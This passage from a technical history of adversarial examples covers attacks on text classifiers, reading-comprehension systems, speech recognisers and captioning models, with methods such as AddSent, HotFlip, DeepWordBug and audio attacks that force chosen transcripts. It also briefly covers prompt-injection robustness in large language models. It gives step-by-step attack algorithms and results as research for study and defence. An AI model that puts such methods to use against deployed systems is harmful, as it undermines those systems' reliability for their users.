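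They wanted a more accurate classifier, and wrote that the method was "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary", since a perturbed embedding corresponds to no word and an attacker presumably has no access to the embedding layer. A second version, virtual adversarial training, uses the perturbation that most changes the network's probabilities, whatever the right answer is, so the network can also learn from unlabelled reviews. The table gives error rates on 25,000 test reviews from IMDB, a film website.

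| Perturbation during training | Reviews perturbed | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 7.39% |
| Random | labelled | 7.20% |
| Adversarial | labelled | 6.21% |
| Random | labelled and unlabelled | 6.78% |
| Virtual adversarial | labelled and unlabelled | 5.91% |

Random perturbations helped much less than adversarial ones, for the same reason that random noise had done little to fool image classifiers. On Rotten Tomatoes, a dataset of short review snippets, however, virtual adversarial training alone raised the error from 17.9% to 19.1%. Even without perturbations, the network in the first row made about a third as many test errors as the one that Papernot and colleagues fooled, though it was trained on far more reviews.

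Adversarial training also changed which word embeddings were close together. In the ordinary network, "bad" was the third-nearest word to "good", because the two appear in the same places in sentences. After adversarial training, it was the nineteenth. Words with nearby embeddings therefore may not have similar meanings, so an attacker who replaces a word with a nearby one may change the text's meaning.

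An embedding perturbation can show how steeply a network's answer changes around a text, but it can't show that any real text produces that change. Miyato and colleagues reported that an $\epsilon$ of 5 worked well on IMDB, where $\epsilon$ limits the total perturbation across the whole review. After their rescaling, the embeddings of two unrelated words, with 256 numbers each, typically lie about 23 apart (the square root of 2 × 256), so replacing one word would usually exceed the limit several times over. A network that resists perturbations within this limit may therefore still fail when someone changes a word.

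*Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) reports that, in another model, perturbations can change embeddings substantially while the real token nearest to each one stays the same. In *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tried to narrow the gap between perturbed embeddings and real words by letting each embedding move only along directions that lead to real words, in practice the ten nearest. Researchers can then see which replacement word a perturbation is moving towards.

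The method is still used, now on newer networks. Searching for harmful prompts is slow, so developers of large language models have used embedding perturbations as a faster form of adversarial training, as *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) explains. This can give weaker protection than simpler training. *SecPO* (2026) reports tests of six such set-ups against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model is given to process. Attacks succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% for a model trained only on a fixed set of texts. The paper's later experiments used real text again, partly because real attackers supply text rather than embeddings.

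### Attacking a sequence as it arrives

The 2016 attack on reviews needs the complete text before it can begin, so it can't be used against a network that processes live speech or sensor readings. In *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2019) explained that an attacker who waits to learn more about the input has less of it left to change. They trained a recurrent network to imitate an attack that has access to the whole recording, but to use only the audio received so far when deciding when to emit five short bursts of noise. Against a classifier of ten spoken commands, it succeeded up to 43.5% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the attack with the whole recording.

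Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin (2020), in *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks*, gave the attacker an easier task. She sees the current input and can alter it before the network receives it. She also knows the weights and the network's current state $h$. Let $V(h)$ be a number that grows as the state moves away from the correct answer, and let $f$ be the function that updates the state. At each step she adds

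$$d = \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_h V(h)^{T}\,\nabla_x f(h,x)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ limits the change. She doesn't have to unfold the network or know any future input, and the work grows only in proportion to the sequence's length. On a recurrent network that read handwritten digits one row of pixels at a time, changes of up to 0.1 per pixel cut accuracy from 96% to 29.76%.

Deka and colleagues also tried movie reviews, going through each one once in reading order. They used the language model GPT-2 to propose 20 words that fitted the preceding four, and chose the nearest one on the side the perturbation pointed to. They meant this to fix the grammar, but some sentences still made no sense. In one review, "so bad that even christopher lee cannot save it" became "so forgive that even christopher lee cannot believe it".

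Forecasting systems raise a further difficulty because the same reading appears in many overlapping windows of data, but an attacker can alter it only once. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) computes and stores one perturbation per time step, so each new reading needs only one new calculation. In *INTARG*, Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) attacked forecasts of household electricity use and reported up to 2.42 times the error while changing fewer than 10% of time steps. They describe these as the steps where the forecaster is most confident, but their rule selects steps where its range of likely values is unusually wide, which normally indicates low confidence. They also measured the error only at the attacked steps, so part of the increase may come from picking moments that were hard to forecast anyway.

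## 2017 and 2018: changing letters, adding sentences and swapping synonyms

The 2016 attack on movie reviews had no safeguard against changing what a review meant. One new word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so anyone who attacks a text-processing system has to show that the original correct answer is still correct for the altered text.

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, managed this without rephrasing the original text. They added a sentence that looked relevant to the question but did not answer it. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Textual Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Models*, credit them with the first adversarial examples for deep networks that process text. The attack on movie reviews came a year earlier, but it was Jia and Liang's work that quickly drew language researchers to the subject.

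### Adding a sentence to the paragraph

Jia and Liang attacked systems built for SQuAD, a set of 107,785 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. A system answers each question by picking out a run of words from the paragraph. Its F1 score measures how much those words overlap with the correct answer, with 100 for a perfect match. At the time, the best system scored 84.7 and people scored 91.2, so machines seemed to read almost as well as people.

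Their main attack, AddSent, builds the extra sentence in four steps:

1. Change what the question asks. A program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with words that have nearby embeddings. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign television.
2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one, from a list covering 26 types. Here the fake answer is "Central Park".
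3. Join the two into a statement, using about 50 hand-written grammar rules. The result is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Pay people to repair the statement. Five crowdworkers each edit it, and three others throw out any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer.

The attacker tries the surviving versions on the system and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A variant called AddOneSent picks one surviving version at random and adds it, so it needs no access to the system.

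AddAny adds ten words that don't have to be grammatical. The search starts with ten random common words and, in each round, goes through the positions in random order. At each position it tries 20 other common words and every word in the question, and keeps the one that most lowers the system's expected F1 score, which is calculated from the probabilities the system assigns to possible answers. The search uses the expected score because the F1 score of the system's top answer stays the same until that answer changes. If three rounds fail, the search adds four new random starting points and continues for three more rounds. This can take thousands of queries per question.

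Jia and Liang ran every attack on four systems, using 1,000 questions.

| Added to the paragraph | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.7 |
| The most damaging approved sentence (AddSent) | 31.3 |
| A random approved sentence (AddOneSent) | 43.4 |
| Ten words chosen by search (AddAny) | 6.7 |
| Ten words chosen by search, with no special use of the question's words (AddCommon) | 46.1 |

They then tried AddSent on twelve systems they had not used while developing it. Across all sixteen systems, the average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4.

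People also did worse on the altered paragraphs. Their F1 was 92.6 on the originals, 79.5 on AddSent and 89.2 on AddOneSent. Jia and Liang thought AddOneSent better measured how much the added sentences confuse people, because AddSent keeps the worst result from up to five versions of a paragraph. Even if five groups read the same unaltered paragraph, one would probably make a mistake. The errors support this explanation. When people got a question wrong only after the change, they had taken their answer from the added sentence 27.3% of the time, compared with 96.6% for the systems. AddOneSent therefore gives the fair comparison, with people losing 3.4 points and the sixteen systems about 29.

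### Oversensitive and overstable models

Jia and Liang pointed out that these failures are the opposite of those found in image classifiers. An image classifier that changes its answer because of an invisible pattern is oversensitive, since it treats two inputs with the same meaning as different. The reading systems they tested were overstable, because they treated sentences with different meanings as the same. Asked where Tesla moved in 1880, such a system may take its answer from a sentence about where Tadakatsu moved in 1881, because most of the words match.

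The cases where a system resisted the attack also suggest that it was matching words. One system, the BiDAF ensemble, was more likely to stay correct when the question shared four consecutive words with the original paragraph, which happened in 41.5% of its successes and 21.0% of its failures. The ensemble also did better on short questions, where changing one word leaves the added sentence with little in common with the question.

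Sentences made for one system also lowered the others' scores. The sentences AddSent chose to fool a single Match-LSTM network, another of the four systems, cut its F1 to 27.3 and left the other three between 33 and 40. The ten-word sequences that AddAny found for the same network cut its F1 to 7.6 but left the others between 54 and 61. AddAny's much lower scores thus depend heavily on quirks of each system, while AddSent mostly exploits a weakness they share.

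Retraining helped BiDAF mainly against added sentences like those in its new training data. When Jia and Liang added unedited AddSent sentences to that data, the system's F1 on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they put the added sentence at the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained system scored 39.2, hardly better than the original's 34.3. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject a few stock answers.

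*Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) confirmed that a system trained on AddSent did badly when the extra sentence appeared elsewhere, and reported that training with more varied additions improved its scores on all the adversarial test sets. In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) found that ELECTRA-base, a network with 110 million parameters, gave exactly the right answer to 85.46% of ordinary questions and 68.90% of AddSent questions. Training on AddSent examples raised the AddSent score to 88.43%. The training and test sentences came from the same procedure, so, as with the earlier system, this doesn't establish that the network became better at reading comprehension.

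### HotFlip: finding the most damaging letter

Another way to keep the correct answer unchanged is to make changes that people overlook, such as typing errors. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used the gradient to find the single letter whose replacement does the most harm to a classifier that processes text one character at a time.

Such a classifier receives each character as a one-hot vector. To replace letter $a$ with letter $b$ at position $i$, the attacker adds a vector $v$ with −1 in the place for $a$, 1 in the place for $b$ and 0 everywhere else. If the loss $J$ changed in a straight line, the effect would be the gradient multiplied by this vector:

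$$J(x+v) - J(x) \;\approx\; \nabla_x J^{T} v \;=\; \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

Backpropagation gives a gradient for every letter at every position, including letters that don't appear there, so one forward pass and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every possible swap.

Suppose that the text is the word "tea", the alphabet has four letters, and the gradient of the loss is as follows.

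| Position | Now | a | e | s | t | Best swap | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | t | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | t to s | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |
| 2 | e | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | e to t | 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8 |
| 3 | a | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | a to s | 0.4 − (−0.1) = 0.5 |

The largest number in the table is for "s" in the first position, but the "t" already there has a gradient of 0.6, so the swap gains little. The attacker instead changes the "e" to "t", which gives "tta". Ebrahimi and colleagues would also have forbidden "sea", because they allowed a swap only if the result was not a word in the vocabulary. A reader can work out the intended word from a typing error, but may assume that a real word is the one the writer meant.

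The estimate also works for words. The gradient for a one-hot entry equals that word's embedding multiplied by the gradient of the embedding layer, so subtracting two entries gives the estimate. This would have separated "superb" from "Tuesday" in the 2016 attack example. Later researchers used the same estimate to build triggers, which are short token sequences that cause errors on many different inputs.

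One swap is often not enough, and the best pair of swaps may not include the best single one. HotFlip therefore uses a beam search, which keeps the $b$ most promising altered texts at each step, recomputes the gradient for each, and extends them by one change. The score of a sequence of $r$ changes is the sum of its estimates:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \nabla_x J(x_{k-1})^{T}\, v_k$$

Here $v_k$ is the vector for the $k$-th change, and $x_{k-1}$ is the text just before that change. The search needs on the order of $br$ forward passes and as many backward passes. Measuring the real loss after every possible swap would take about $brL|V|$ forward passes, where $L$ is the length of the text and $|V|$ is the size of the alphabet. With ten texts in the beam, ten changes, 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, that is about 1.4 million forward passes, compared with about 100 forward and 100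 backward passes for the search.

HotFlip can also insert or delete a letter. It treats either edit as a series of swaps, because every later letter in the word moves by one place. It divides the estimate by the length of the combined change vector, $\sqrt{2N}$ for $N$ swaps, so that edits aren't favored just because they need more swaps.

### How well the letter swaps worked

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a network that sorts articles from AG's News, a standard collection, into world, sports, business and science. HotFlip could change up to 10% of the characters and changed 4.18% on average. It fooled the classifier on more than 90% of articles, even counting only wrong answers given with at least 90% confidence. Changing only "mood" to "mooP" in a story about Soweto switched the classifier's answer from world news to science, though it had been only 57% confident in the right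 class.

To test the effect on people, crowdworkers labelled 600 articles, half of them altered. Their median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean articles and 85.71% on the altered ones. This is good evidence that most of the altered articles kept their topic, which a reader can usually recognise from a few intact words. It does not show that letter changes are equally harmless where one word decides the answer.

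Ebrahimi and colleagues suggested that character-level networks are fragile because they compute an embedding for any string of letters, so a misspelled word can get an embedding close to that of a different real word. After HotFlip changed "local" to "loral", the nearest words in the network's internal representation were "moral" and "coral".

They also trained the classifier on altered text. To save time, they computed the gradient once for each training article and made all the swaps together, whereas the attacker in the test used the full beam search.

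| Training | Error on clean articles | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| With noise added to the embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| With random letter swaps | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| With HotFlip swaps | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Adding noise to the embeddings, as Miyato and colleagues did, helped less than using real letter swaps, which is consistent with the idea that a point between letters is a poor substitute for a letter. Even against the best defence, the attacker succeeded more than two-thirds of the time. The test covered only swaps because insertions and deletions were too slow to generate during training.

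HotFlip's weak point is its straight-line estimate of how a swap changes the loss. A swap moves one entry of a vector from 0 to 1 and another from 1 to 0, and the loss may curve a great deal over that distance. Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *White-to-Black*, therefore used the gradient only to shortlist swaps, then ran the classifier on the candidates. Against a detector of abusive comments, this took an average of 3.2 swaps, compared with 4.5 for HotFlip with a beam of ten, but a complete attack took almost three times as long. Most of the difference in swaps came from comments full of repeated insults. For the other 85% of comments, the averages were 1.66 and 2.16, and HotFlip needed only slightly more without a beam (2.24).

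In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a shortlist of 50 tokens in the same way against six language models from the GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families. The tokens chosen from the shortlist disrupt all six models more than random tokens put in the same randomly selected positions. The gradient and the direct check both contribute to that result, so it does not measure how good the estimate is by itself.

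### Misspelling the words that matter most

HotFlip requires the classifier's weights. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, presented DeepWordBug, which needs only the probabilities the classifier returns for submitted texts. It uses them to find the words that matter most to the classification, then misspells those words.

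The simplest of its four scores, Replace-1, puts an "unknown" token in place of a word and measures how far the classifier's output $F$ for the current class falls:

$$\text{R1S}(x_i) = F(x_1, \dots, x_i, \dots, x_n) - F(x_1, \dots, \text{unknown}, \dots, x_n)$$

If a review scores 0.95 for "positive" as written and 0.60 without the word "heart", that word's score is the difference, 0.35. The temporal head score compares the output for the text up to and including a word with the output for the text that stops just before it. The temporal tail score compares the output for the text from the word to the end with the output for the text that starts just after it. A combined score adds the head score to a weighted tail score.

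DeepWordBug then changes a letter in each of the highest-scoring words until it reaches its limit. It can swap two neighbouring letters, replace one, delete one or insert one, so "Team" may become "Taem", "Texm", "Tem" or "Tezam". All four edits usually have the same effect on a word-level classifier. It gives every word outside its fixed dictionary the same "unknown" embedding, so the misspelling in effect deletes the word.

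Gao and colleagues tested the attack on eight datasets, making up to 30 letter edits per text. The table shows what share of its original accuracy each classifier lost on average.

| How the attacker chose words or characters | Word-level LSTM | Character-level network |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.8% | 11.0% |
| By the size of the gradient | 21.0% | 22.1% |
| Replace-1 | 63.0% | 48.6% |
| Temporal head | 44.4% | 11.1% |
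| Temporal tail | 68.1% | 31.8% |
| Combined | 64.4% | 30.4% |

The original table lists an average drop in accuracy of 16.5% for the gradient method on the word-level network, but that average counts the drop on AG's News as 10%, when accuracy there fell from 90.5% to 48.5%, a relative drop of 46%. The black-box scores still do far better after this correction. Gao and colleagues concluded that the gradient is a poor measure of a word's importance. A narrower explanation is that they used only the gradient's size, which ignores where the word's embedding will move, whereas Replace-1 measures the change the attack then makes.

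Thirty edits is a generous limit, because the average AG's News text had about 41 words, so an attacker who changes one letter per word could misspell nearly three quarters of them. Oddly, random misspelling lowered accuracy on that dataset by only about one point. The altered emails vary in quality. One spam message needed only "nwes" and "thuosands" to pass as legitimate, while a legitimate message became spam only after it contained passages such as "woulg yuo hvae". Gao and colleagues considered their samples readable but did not test them on people. Vijayaraghavan et al. (2019), in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, objected that so many misspellings can permanently change a text's meaning.

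In the spam dataset, 70% of the "unknown" token's occurrences were in spam, so misspelling words tended to make a message look more like spam. The attack therefore worked better on legitimate messages than on the spam that a spammer would want to disguise.

On AG's News, replacing single letters cut accuracy from 88.45% to 12.28%, and a spelling corrector brought it back to 74.85%. The corrector helped much less when the attacker deleted two letters from each word, raising accuracy only from 14.25% to 33.67%. Training on 20,000 altered texts raised accuracy on such texts from about 12% to 62%.

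According to *perturber* (2026), which describes a service for altering test questions, a typing error makes a current language model split a common word into unusual pieces that rarely appeared together in its training data. These models have no single "unknown" token for misspelled words. *perturber* lists twelve cases in which a small, plausible edit made a model give a wrong answer. Chan and colleagues randomly replaced 5% of the characters in GPT-2's input with neighbours on the keyboard, and the model's average loss in predicting text rose from 3.92 to 5.91.

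### Breeding sentences out of synonyms

Misspellings are easy to spot, and a spelling corrector can remove many of them. Replacing words with synonyms keeps the spelling correct, but the attacker must make sure the new words really are synonyms. HotFlip tried this on a classifier of movie-review sentences. A new word had to have an embedding close to the old one (a cosine similarity above 0.8) and the same part of speech, and it could not be another form of the same word. Common function words were left unchanged. Under these rules, HotFlip found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two changed words, from 2% of the sentences the classifier had got right. In one, a reviewer calls "Enigma" a good name for an obtuse film, and changing "good" to "terrific" made the classifier label the negative review as positive.

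Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, had far more success with looser limits and no access to the weights. Their basic operation, Perturb, changes one word:

1. Pick a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours and leaving out articles and prepositions.
2. Find its eight nearest neighbours in a set of embeddings, and drop any that are too far away.
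3. Ask a language model how well each candidate fits the surrounding words, and keep the best four.
4. Use the candidate that most raises the classifier's probability for the wrong class.

For the second step, Alzantot and colleagues used embeddings separate from the classifier's own, which other researchers had adjusted to make a word's nearest neighbours its synonyms. They did this because ordinary embeddings can put "good" close to "bad", as Miyato and colleagues had found.

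A genetic algorithm then combines such changes. It begins with 60 copies of the text, each with one change, and scores each copy by the probability the classifier gives to the wrong class. If none fools the classifier, it keeps the best copy and creates 59 more. For each new copy, it picks two parents, with better copies more likely to be chosen, takes each word from one parent or the other at random, and applies Perturb once more. It repeats this for up to 20 generations, and an attack that uses all 20 needs about 6,000 queries.

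The main target was an LSTM that classified 90% of IMDB reviews correctly. The attack succeeded on 97% of 1,000 reviews and changed an average of 14.7% of the words. Applying Perturb greedily, without breeding, succeeded on 52% and changed 19% of the words. In one review, "terrible acting, terrible plot" became "horrific acting, horrific plot", which, along with a few other changes, switched the classification from negative to positive.

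A second network judged whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The attack succeeded on 70% of 500 pairs and changed 23% of the words. Alzantot and colleagues attributed the lower success rate to the shortness of the sentences they could alter, which averaged nine words.

Twenty volunteers then read 100 of the altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment. The study gives no figure for unaltered reviews, so it is unclear how many of the mismatches came from the attack and how many from ordinary disagreement. The volunteers also rated how similar each altered review was to its original, from 1 for very similar to 4 for very different. Alzantot and colleagues called the average of 2.23 a small difference, but it is close to the scale's midpoint of 2.5. The evidence that most reviews kept their sentiment is much stronger than the evidence that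 readers would hardly notice the changes.

Alzantot and colleagues made 1,000 adversarial examples from training reviews, added them to the 25,000 originals and trained a new network. It classified nearly all of the added examples correctly but resisted new attacks no better than the old one. They took this as a sign of how varied their examples were. However, the added examples made up only about 4% of the training data, and the researchers had made them all in advance against the old network. HotFlip's adversarial training, which was more successful, generated new examples as the network learned.

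### Rephrasing whole sentences

Jia and Liang considered paraphrasing the natural equivalent of an invisible change to an image, but thought programs could not yet paraphrase well enough. A year later, two groups tried it using machine translation.

In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) trained a network to rewrite a sentence in a chosen grammatical form. They started with a collection of Czech sentences and their English translations. A translation system produced a second English version of each Czech sentence, giving over 50 million pairs of English sentences, and a parser labelled the structure of both sentences in each pair. The attacker picks a template, the top two levels of a parse tree, and the network rewrites the sentence to fit it. For example, "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer"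 became "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure", and a classifier that had labelled the original correctly misclassified the paraphrase.

Iyyer and colleagues counted a sentence as broken if any of ten rewritten versions changed a correct answer.

| Task | Broken by rewriting to a template | Broken by plain back-translation | People who still gave the original label (template) | Broken after retraining |
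|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of movie reviews | 41.8% | 20.2% | 77.1% | 31.4% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 33.8% | 20.4% | 77.7% | 19.8% |

Up to a quarter of the apparent mistakes may have been correct answers, because rewriting had changed the meaning of the sentences. Classifiers retrained with rewritten sentences lost almost no accuracy on ordinary text. But training and testing used the same templates, and Iyyer and colleagues warned that the gain from retraining might not extend to other templates.

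Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, looked for rules that break a model on many inputs. They generated paraphrases by translating a sentence into Portuguese and French and back, and scored each paraphrase $x'$ by how probable it was compared with getting the original sentence $x$ back:

$$S(x, x') = \min\left(1,\; \frac{P(x' \mid x)}{P(x \mid x)}\right)$$

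Dividing by $P(x \mid x)$ makes the scores of different sentences comparable. When a paraphrase that scored high enough changed the model's answer, a program turned the difference into candidate rules, such as replacing "What" with "Which" before a noun. It discarded rules that changed the meaning too often and picked a small set that together caused as many errors as possible. In a model that answers questions about pictures, the "What" to "Which" rule made 3.9% of the correct answers wrong, and writing "colour" for "color" made 2.2% wrong. In a reading comprehension system, adding a second question mark made 3% of the correct answers wrong.

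Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 people with graduate training in the field to write such rules. These hand-written rules turned 3.0% of correct answers about pictures and 3.3% of correct sentiment judgements into errors. The same people also checked the automatic rules, and the ones they accepted caused errors in 14.2% and 10.9%. For the picture questions, they accepted fewer than 9 of the 20 automatic rules and rejected ones such as changing "on" to "in". Retraining on sentences altered by the accepted rules cut the errors those same rules caused from 12.6% to 1.4% for picture questions and 3.4% for sentiment.

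### Access to the model and assumptions about meaning

| Attack | What the attacker needs from the model | Why the right answer should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| AddOneSent | Nothing | People reject sentences that answer the question |
| AddSent | Answers to up to five queries | The same |
| AddAny | Probabilities, from thousands of queries | A jumble of words should answer nothing |
| HotFlip on letters | The weights | Readers see through typing errors, and no swap may make a dictionary word |
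| HotFlip on words | The weights | The new word has a close embedding and the same part of speech |
| DeepWordBug | Probabilities, from about one query per word | Readers see through typing errors |
| Genetic algorithm | Probabilities, from thousands of queries | The new word is a near neighbour and fits its context |
| Rewriting to a template | Ten answers | A similarity filter removes bad paraphrases |
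| Replacement rules | Answers to many paraphrases | Back-translation scores the meaning, then people check |

Access to the weights reduced the computation an attack needed but gave the attacker no information about meaning. HotFlip, with full access, found 41 examples under strict rules about synonyms, while the genetic algorithm, with no access, succeeded on 97% of reviews under looser rules. The two also had different targets and limits on how many words they could change, so their success rates are weak evidence of which search is stronger. Ribeiro and colleagues compared HotFlip's low yield on sentiment with about 33% for their own paraphrases, but that figure relied on people picking the best of five paraphrases. Automatic selection produced a valid example 26% of the time.

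These researchers also had no common measure of how much a text had changed. Counting changed letters works for typing errors but rates "not" and "now" as almost the same. Distances between embeddings suit synonyms, but *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* points out that a misspelled word may have no embedding. Asking people is more reliable, but the studies asked them different questions. Ebrahimi and colleagues asked for the topic of an article, Alzantot and colleagues for the sentiment of a review and its similarity to the original, and Jia and Liang for the answer to a question. A text can pass one of these tests and fail another, and only later audits applied the same standard to several attacks.

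## 2017 to 2020: attacks on speech recognition, translation, dialogue and image reconstruction

An ImageNet classifier can be wrong about a photograph in 999 ways. A speech recogniser that picks one of 28 symbols fifty times a second can produce about $10^{72}$ different symbol sequences for a single second of sound. Many of these differ too little to matter, since an attacker gains nothing by turning "test sentence" into "test sentense". In other tasks two outputs can differ in every word and both be right, as with two good captions for one picture. Anyone attacking such a system first has to decide what counts as a wrong answer. Researchers settled on five goals:

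| Goal | What counts as success |
|---|---|
| A chosen output | The model returns exactly the transcript, caption or picture the attacker picked |
| A chosen word | The word appears anywhere in the output |
| A missing word | A word disappears from the output and the rest stays the same |
| No overlap | No word of the new output matches the original output at the same position |
| Lower quality | The output scores much worse against a correct reference |

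### Making a recording transcribe as any phrase

In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) aimed for the hardest of these goals, an exact transcript. An earlier attack, Houdini, had worked only for target phrases that sounded like the original. Carlini and Wagner attacked DeepSpeech, a recurrent network that splits a recording into 50 frames per second and, for each frame, assigns a probability to every letter, the space and a special "blank" symbol.

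The network never learns which frame belongs to which letter, because its training data pair whole recordings with whole sentences. To get from frames to text, it merges repeated symbols and then drops the blanks, so the frames "a a b blank blank b" become "abb". Many frame sequences, called alignments, give the same text. The probability of a phrase $p$ is the sum over all of its alignments $\pi$:

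$$\Pr(p \mid y) = \sum_{\pi \in \Pi(p,y)} \; \prod_i y^{i}_{\pi_i}$$

Here $y^i_{\pi_i}$ is the probability of the symbol $\pi_i$ at frame $i$. Suppose there are two frames. In the first, "a" has probability 0.5 and the blank has 0.4. In the second, "a" has 0.3 and the blank has 0.6. Three alignments produce the phrase "a", namely "a a", "a blank" and "blank a", with probabilities 0.15, 0.30 and 0.12, so the phrase has probability 0.57. The negative logarithm of this sum is the alignment loss, usually called CTC loss. Its gradient can be computed back through the network and the sound processing to the raw recording.

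Carlini and Wagner measured the perturbation $\delta$ in decibels relative to the recording $x$:

$$dB_x(\delta) = \max_i 20\log_{10}|\delta_i| \;-\; \max_i 20\log_{10}|x_i|$$

This is the L-infinity norm on a logarithmic scale. At −20 dB the perturbation's loudest point is a tenth as large as the recording's, and at −40 dB a hundredth. Minimising the maximum directly tends to oscillate, so they minimised the perturbation's squared L2 norm plus a constant times the alignment loss, while limiting its decibel level. They lowered that limit after each success, as in their L-infinity attack on images.

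They took 100 clips from Mozilla's Common Voice collection and gave each one ten random target phrases. Every attack produced its target phrase exactly. The added noise averaged −31 dB, which means its peak was about 3% as high as the recording's. They compared this to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and someone talking. But 95% of the results lay between −15 and −45 dB, and at −15 dB the peak is 18% as high, which a listener might well notice. They invited readers to listen to the samples but ran no listening test.

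The alignment loss wastes some effort. If the network already transcribes "ABCX" and the target is "ABCD", the search keeps making the "A" more like an "A". Carlini and Wagner therefore added a second stage, which keeps the alignment that the first stage found and uses a margin loss like the one in their image attack:

$$\ell(y,t) = \max\Big(\max_{t' \neq t} y_{t'} - y_t,\; 0\Big)$$

(They print the two terms in the opposite order, which would lower the target symbol's score, but their description fits the order given here.) The loss for a frame is zero once the target symbol has the highest score. They also gave each frame its own constant, since some characters are harder to produce than others. This cut the average distortion to −38 dB. The quieter examples are reliable only if the system takes the most probable symbol in each frame. With a beam search, which compares several candidate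 transcripts, the output was often close to the target but didn't match it.

The same method caused five-second clips of classical music to be transcribed as chosen sentences with a perturbation at −20 dB, and produced text at the maximum rate of 50 characters per second with one at −18 dB. Silencing speech was easiest, requiring less than −45 dB. This helps explain why long recordings are easier to attack than short ones. The attacker can silence unneeded sounds and keep a sequence that nearly matches the target.

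A single fast gradient sign step could spoil a transcript but could not produce a chosen one, which counts against the 2014 linear explanation of adversarial examples. Along the direction of that step, the loss fell quickly at first and then levelled off far above the value needed, whereas the iterative search found a direction that reached that value. Carlini and Wagner attributed the single step's failure to the sound processing and the many recurrent steps, which together make the output strongly nonlinear.

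In 2018 these examples posed little practical danger, because the attacker needed the model's weights and the examples stopped working when a loudspeaker played them to a microphone. Even slight random noise removed the target phrase. Carlini and Wagner made an example that survived noise at −30 dB by averaging over random noise during the search, as Athalye and colleagues had done with viewpoints. This added about 10 dB of distortion, and making an example survive MP3 compression added about 15 dB. Researchers including Carlini and Wagner had already made hidden voice commands that worked over the air, but these were newly synthesised sounds, not altered recordings. *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (2018) attacked DeepSpeech without using its weights, on 100 Common Voice clips with random two-word targets.

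### Choosing the caption of a photograph

An image captioning system uses a convolutional network to turn a photograph into a list of features, and a recurrent network to turn those features into a sentence, one word at a time. In *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) attacked one such system, Show-and-Tell, with a method they named Show-and-Fool. Because the input is still an image, they could reuse the Carlini and Wagner image attack and change only the loss.

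For an exact caption, the loss adds up a margin at each position, comparing the score of the wanted word with the highest score of any other word. For keywords, the attacker doesn't mind where they appear, so the loss takes the best position for each keyword $K_j$:

$$\sum_{j}\;\min_{t}\;\max\Big(-\epsilon,\;\max_{k\neq K_j} z_t^{(k)} - z_t^{(K_j)}\Big)$$

Here $z_t^{(k)}$ is the network's score for word $k$ at position $t$, and $\epsilon$ is the margin the attacker wants. Two keywords can compete for the same position. If "dog" and "cat" are the top two candidates for the second word, the loss is nearly zero for both, but only one can appear there. Chen and colleagues therefore excluded the other keywords from a position once one keyword had the top score there. The network also uses the preceding words to score the next one, but the attacker doesn't know what the final sentence will be.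 Chen and colleagues therefore started with the original caption and replaced it every five steps with the network's current output.

On 1,000 photographs, the system gave the exact target caption 95.8% of the time. When the target was one, two or three keywords, its captions included them all 97.1%, 97.5% and 96.0% of the time. It captioned a photograph of a stop sign "A brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed". The targets were captions that the system had generated for other photographs, because it cannot produce every sentence. The experiment therefore shows only that an attacker can make the system replace one of its usual captions with another.

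Chen and colleagues argued that captioning systems are inherently harder to attack than classifiers. As evidence, they used two attacks to change 800 photographs so that the convolutional network gave a wrong label every time, then captioned the changed photographs. Only 34.5% of the captions for one attack and 22.4% for the other contained any word related to the new label. So changing the label often fails to change the caption. But captions aren't necessarily hard to change, because the attack aimed at the caption succeeded far more often and with smaller perturbations (an average L2 size of 2.2, against 15.6 and 2.9 for the two attacks on the label).

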